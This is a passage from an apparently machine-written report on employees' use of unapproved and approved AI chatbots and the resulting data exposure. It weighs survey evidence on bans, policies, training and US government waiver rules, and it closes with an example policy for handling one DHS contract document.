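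By this estimate, an employer that governs only its own accounts covers about two thirds of the work and can't see the remaining third, which is still a lot. Harmonic sells software for monitoring that third, so it has a commercial interest in a higher estimate.

### Can approved tools leak too?

BlackFog, whose January survey gave the 49% figure for unapproved use, published another survey in November 2026. It asked 400 IT security decision-makers, half in the UK and half in the US, at companies with more than 500 employees. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 47% had had sensitive data exposed through AI tools. Of those, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

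This works out at about 188 organisations with an exposure, including 145 where an approved tool was involved. This is good evidence that approval alone does not prevent exposure, but it does not show that approved tools are riskier than unapproved ones, which would require knowing how much people use each kind.

Suppose employees send 100,000 prompts and cause 100 exposures, 77 of them through approved tools and 23 through unapproved ones. The risk per prompt changes completely with the way the prompts divide:

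| Prompts sent to approved tools | Exposures per 1,000 prompts, approved | Exposures per 1,000 prompts, unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 77,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90,000 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Approved tools are about three times as risky as unapproved ones if they receive half the prompts, but unapproved tools are nearly three times as risky if approved tools receive nine in ten. BlackFog's results, as Mitchell reports them, do not include the share of prompts that went to each.

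The 77% figure has other problems. One incident can involve both kinds of tool. Employers are also more likely to notice what happens on a service they manage, and only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. "Company-approved" is also ambiguous. If a company had approved only ChatGPT Enterprise, a security manager might still reasonably count a leak through free ChatGPT as involving an approved tool.

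It is also unclear what respondents meant by exposure. They could have counted a file sent to OpenAI as an exposure whether it went through an Enterprise account, where a contract covers it, or a personal account, where none does.

BlackFog's chief executive, Darren Williams, concluded that security teams "cannot stop at deciding which AI tools employees are allowed to use" and must also control what people put into them. His company sells software for that purpose, but HHS, which has no product to sell, bases its rules on the same idea.

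### Bans

Blocking a website is simple and doesn't depend on an employee's judgement or a filter's accuracy. Netskope reports that 90% of its customers block at least one AI app, and that the average organisation actively blocks ten. A block counts as active only if it has stopped someone from opening the app. The most frequently blocked apps are ZeroGPT, which checks whether AI wrote a text (45% of organisations), and DeepSeek (43%).

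Netskope says such blocks have "generally been very effective". Over the year, the number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, while the average number an organisation used rose only from six to eight. In the 1% of organisations that use the most apps, where Netskope says controls are looser, the number rose from 47 to 89.

The comparison with 1,600 apps is weak because use wouldn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of apps available. Most employees would probably use only a few popular chatbots even if their employer blocked nothing. The top 1% may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as employing more programmers.

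The active blocks are better evidence. If staff at an average organisation use eight apps and have tried to open ten others, the blocks have kept them from more than half of the apps they wanted, at least on the networks and devices that Netskope monitors. This limits how many companies receive the employer's data but not how much each receives, and the number of prompts grew sixfold in the same year.

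Many employers may also be announcing bans they can't enforce. In BlackFog's November survey, only 54% of security leaders said they could block or restrict unapproved AI tools, and 32% said they could detect such use but not consistently stop it.

#### The argument that bans drive use out of sight

Critics of bans say that employees respond by hiding their AI use. Goyal argues in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (2026) that bans add to the risk. Vandy Hamidi, the chief information security officer at the accounting firm BPM, told CSO Online for *The CISO's guide to responding to shadow AI* (2026) that if a company is slow to adopt AI, "it effectively forces the use of shadow AI".

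*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, gives some direct evidence on whether bans work. Eight participants worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and five of them admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop instead of a company device. Even some whose employers allowed AI said they would use it "under the radar" if they had to.

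Five out of eight is not a reliable rate because the sample is so small. These workers also had more to lose than most, since they worried about being slower than their colleagues without AI. The study does show that some people hide their AI use under a ban, and where they do it.

It also shows that a ban can both reduce chatbot use and hide what remains. Suppose 400 employees use chatbots before a ban and the same proportion, five in eight, carry on in secret. The ban has stopped 150 people, but the employer can no longer see what the other 250 are doing. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those 250 people send. Some people will hesitate or not bother to get a whole contract onto a personal laptop, since that takes an extra step such as emailing it home, but they can describe the contract from memory on a phone without any extra step.

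A proper test of the argument would compare workers under a ban with similar workers who are free to use AI, and count AI use on their phones as well as their work computers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that only about 6% of employers in their survey explicitly prohibited chatbots, while 43% encouraged them and 21% allowed them. Bans persisted in some jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, or that demand factual accuracy, such as law. People in those jobs might be more careful with or without a ban, so it would be important to compare them with workers in similar jobs.

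The DHS block of May 2025 doesn't fully fit the argument that bans lead staff to hide their use. The block seems to have led at least one determined user, Gottumukkala, to request an exception instead of hiding his use of ChatGPT. The exception then removed the protection. But DHS has not published how many of its staff switched to their phones.

The argument against bans is strongest when there is no approved alternative, since most workers in BlackFog's January survey thought that the lack of one excused unsupervised use. Blocking public chatbots while providing a good approved one gives people less reason to hide their use. DHS did both, but its acting cyber chief still wanted ChatGPT.

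### Policies and training

Written policies are now almost universal at large companies. In BlackFog's November survey, 98% of security leaders said their organisation had one.

Of the 400 respondents, 98% had a policy and 47% had suffered an exposure, so at least 45% had both. A policy is therefore not enough to prevent exposure. The survey can't show whether policies help, because only about eight respondents had no policy, far too few for a comparison.

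Enforcement varied more. According to Mitchell, 35% had a written policy on what employees must not put in prompts but no technical enforcement, while 56% said they backed their policies with comprehensive technical controls. The 56% figure is probably too high, because only 48% could produce a record of the data types leaving through AI tools. At least 8% of respondents must therefore have called their controls comprehensive without being able to produce such a record. Comparing exposures in the two groups would be more useful than either percentage, but the published figures don't include that comparison. Even that could make companies with better controls look worse, because they would probably detect more exposures.

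Policies may at least teach employees about data handling. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work and tested their knowledge of how it stores and processes data, using questions based on OpenAI's privacy policy. Knowledge was low overall, but people whose employers had a policy on generative AI knew more than those whose employers did not.

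The researchers write that policies "significantly enhance" this knowledge, but a survey can't show that the policies caused it. Employers that write AI policies may also hire more careful people, and workers who already understand the risks may be more likely to notice a policy and report having one. The data is also from about early 2024, when ChatGPT Enterprise had been on sale for only five months.

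Two other results matter for anyone writing a policy. People in organisations with policies used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, so a policy can accompany more AI use. Where there was no policy, people who worried about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer things. Without a policy, then, more of the use comes from people who worry less about privacy, which is close to the opposite of what an employer would want.

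Nirschl and colleagues found no evidence that one type of policy, such as restrictions, changed behaviour more than another, such as awareness measures. With 224 participants divided among several types, they could easily have missed a modest difference. They also didn't measure how often people entered confidential data, the outcome the security experts care about.

Employees who understand an AI policy may still not follow it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of AI disclosure in freelance work, includes a survey that asks about understanding and likely behavior separately. Workers read a client's AI policy and say what they think it permits, then say how they might use AI "in reality". They also mark specific uses as allowed, not allowed, dependent on circumstances, needing a manager's approval, or unclear to them. An employer could run the same exercise on its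 own policy in an afternoon. Rewriting a rule may help if most staff misread it, but it won't help if they understand the rule and plan to ignore it.

The evidence on training has a similar gap, because it doesn't measure leaks. In the Danish survey, workers whose employers provided training used chatbots more (69% against 41%), and they were especially likely to have new tasks involving AI ethics and compliance. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that training offered without encouragement may be meant to prevent misuse. An employer could test Coffman's claim that education makes people the strongest link by training randomly chosen teams first and comparing their policy violations with those of teams still waiting for training.

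#### Leaders' example

No study in this report tests whether staff copy a leader who breaks AI rules. The nearest evidence comes from Denmark, where 76% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used them and 18% used them daily, compared with 41% and 7% where employers took no initiative. Encouragement costs employers almost nothing, yet it was associated with more use than providing either a chatbot or training.

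This suggests that employees respond to what their employer appears to want, though employers may also encourage AI where it is already most useful. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the results held after controlling for firms' size, age and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks. But the finding concerns encouragement to use AI, and people may follow a leader's enthusiasm more readily than a leader's restraint, especially when restraint slows their work.

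### US government rules and the experts' advice

The US rules are more specific than most of what the experts recommended after the CISA story. Wearn asked for clear guidelines, while the HHS rules list the kinds of information staff may not enter. The Coast Guard named the tools members could use and the information markings each could handle, which comes close to Zecurion's advice to match people, tools and types of data.

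HHS also combines its rules with other measures. Users sign in with their work credentials, and they must sign rules of behaviour and complete a security briefing before they get access to the department's chatbot. However, the assessment relies on staff to follow the list of banned inputs and doesn't describe any software that would block those inputs.

HHS writes in the assessment that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization". But OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default, so either HHS was using different terms or the assessment is wrong. Staff need to know which, because it affects how serious a mistake would be.

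The official rules and the experts differ most on exceptions. A DHS directive on AI, in force since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that a waiver can last indefinitely, and that the officer can grant one without telling Congress or the public and without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff.

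Bowman worries mainly about surveillance of the public rather than staff use of chatbots, but the same power could cover a request like Gottumukkala's if the request fell under the directive. This would improve on 2025 because the chief AI officer does not work for CISA's director. It would also be a step back from the department's 2011 rules, which limited a waiver to six months.

Seker had called for leaders to behave consistently and blamed the CISA case on an exception. An unlimited waiver power makes that consistency depend on one official. Waivers must still be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told FedScoop that this leaves "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through".

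### A policy for one contract document

This example shows how the remedies could work together. A DHS agency has drafted a statement of work, marked For Official Use Only (FOUO), for replacing the firewalls in forty offices. The agency hasn't yet invited bids. An employee wants a two-page summary of the document for a manager.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which tool? | DHSChat, and no other AI tool, even one that another department has approved |
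| Which data? | This document, provided that it carries no special designation. The contracting office must agree before anyone combines it with other sensitive files |
| Who may see the chat? | Only people working on this contract |
| What may go into public ChatGPT? | Nothing, unless the employee has an exception, and then only information that is already public |
| Who may grant an exception? | An official at DHS headquarters who does not report to the person asking |
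| When does it end? | On a date written into the exception, when access switches off automatically |
| What enforces this? | DLP software blocks uploads marked FOUO for everyone, including people with exceptions |

The policy should also define uploading to include retyping, photographing or describing the document. Software will often miss a reworded version, so employees need to know that the rule covers it.

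The employee loses very little under these rules, since DHSChat can write the summary. If DHSChat does it badly, the employee needs someone to tell, or the agency will learn about the problem only when people start using something else. Hamidi told CSO Online that his firm has a process for approving new tools and that he doesn't want to "punish people for using AI for increasing their productivity".

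Now suppose that the employee uploads the document to a personal ChatGPT account by mistake. The agency could handle it in this order:

1. The employee reports the upload by the next duty day, as the 2004 FOUO directive required. The agency promises not to discipline anyone for a first mistake that they report promptly, because it may have no other way of finding out about uploads from a phone.
2. The security team records what the employee sent, when, and whether training was switched on. Only then does the employee delete the chat and any copy of the file saved elsewhere in the account.
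3. The agency asks OpenAI to confirm the deletion, and to say if a court order or anything else prevents it.
4. The contracting office decides what an outsider could do with the contents. It might change the installation schedule, for example, or check that no bidder has gained an advantage.
5. The employee's manager finds out why it happened. Someone who had never heard of DHSChat needs different help from someone who found it too slow.
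6. Repeated or concealed uploads go to the personnel office. Olivia Rose, a security consultant, gave CSO Online similar advice, which was to agree in advance on the consequences for "repeat behavior".

If the agency's director made the mistake, DHS headquarters carries out steps two through six, because agency staff should not have to investigate their own director.
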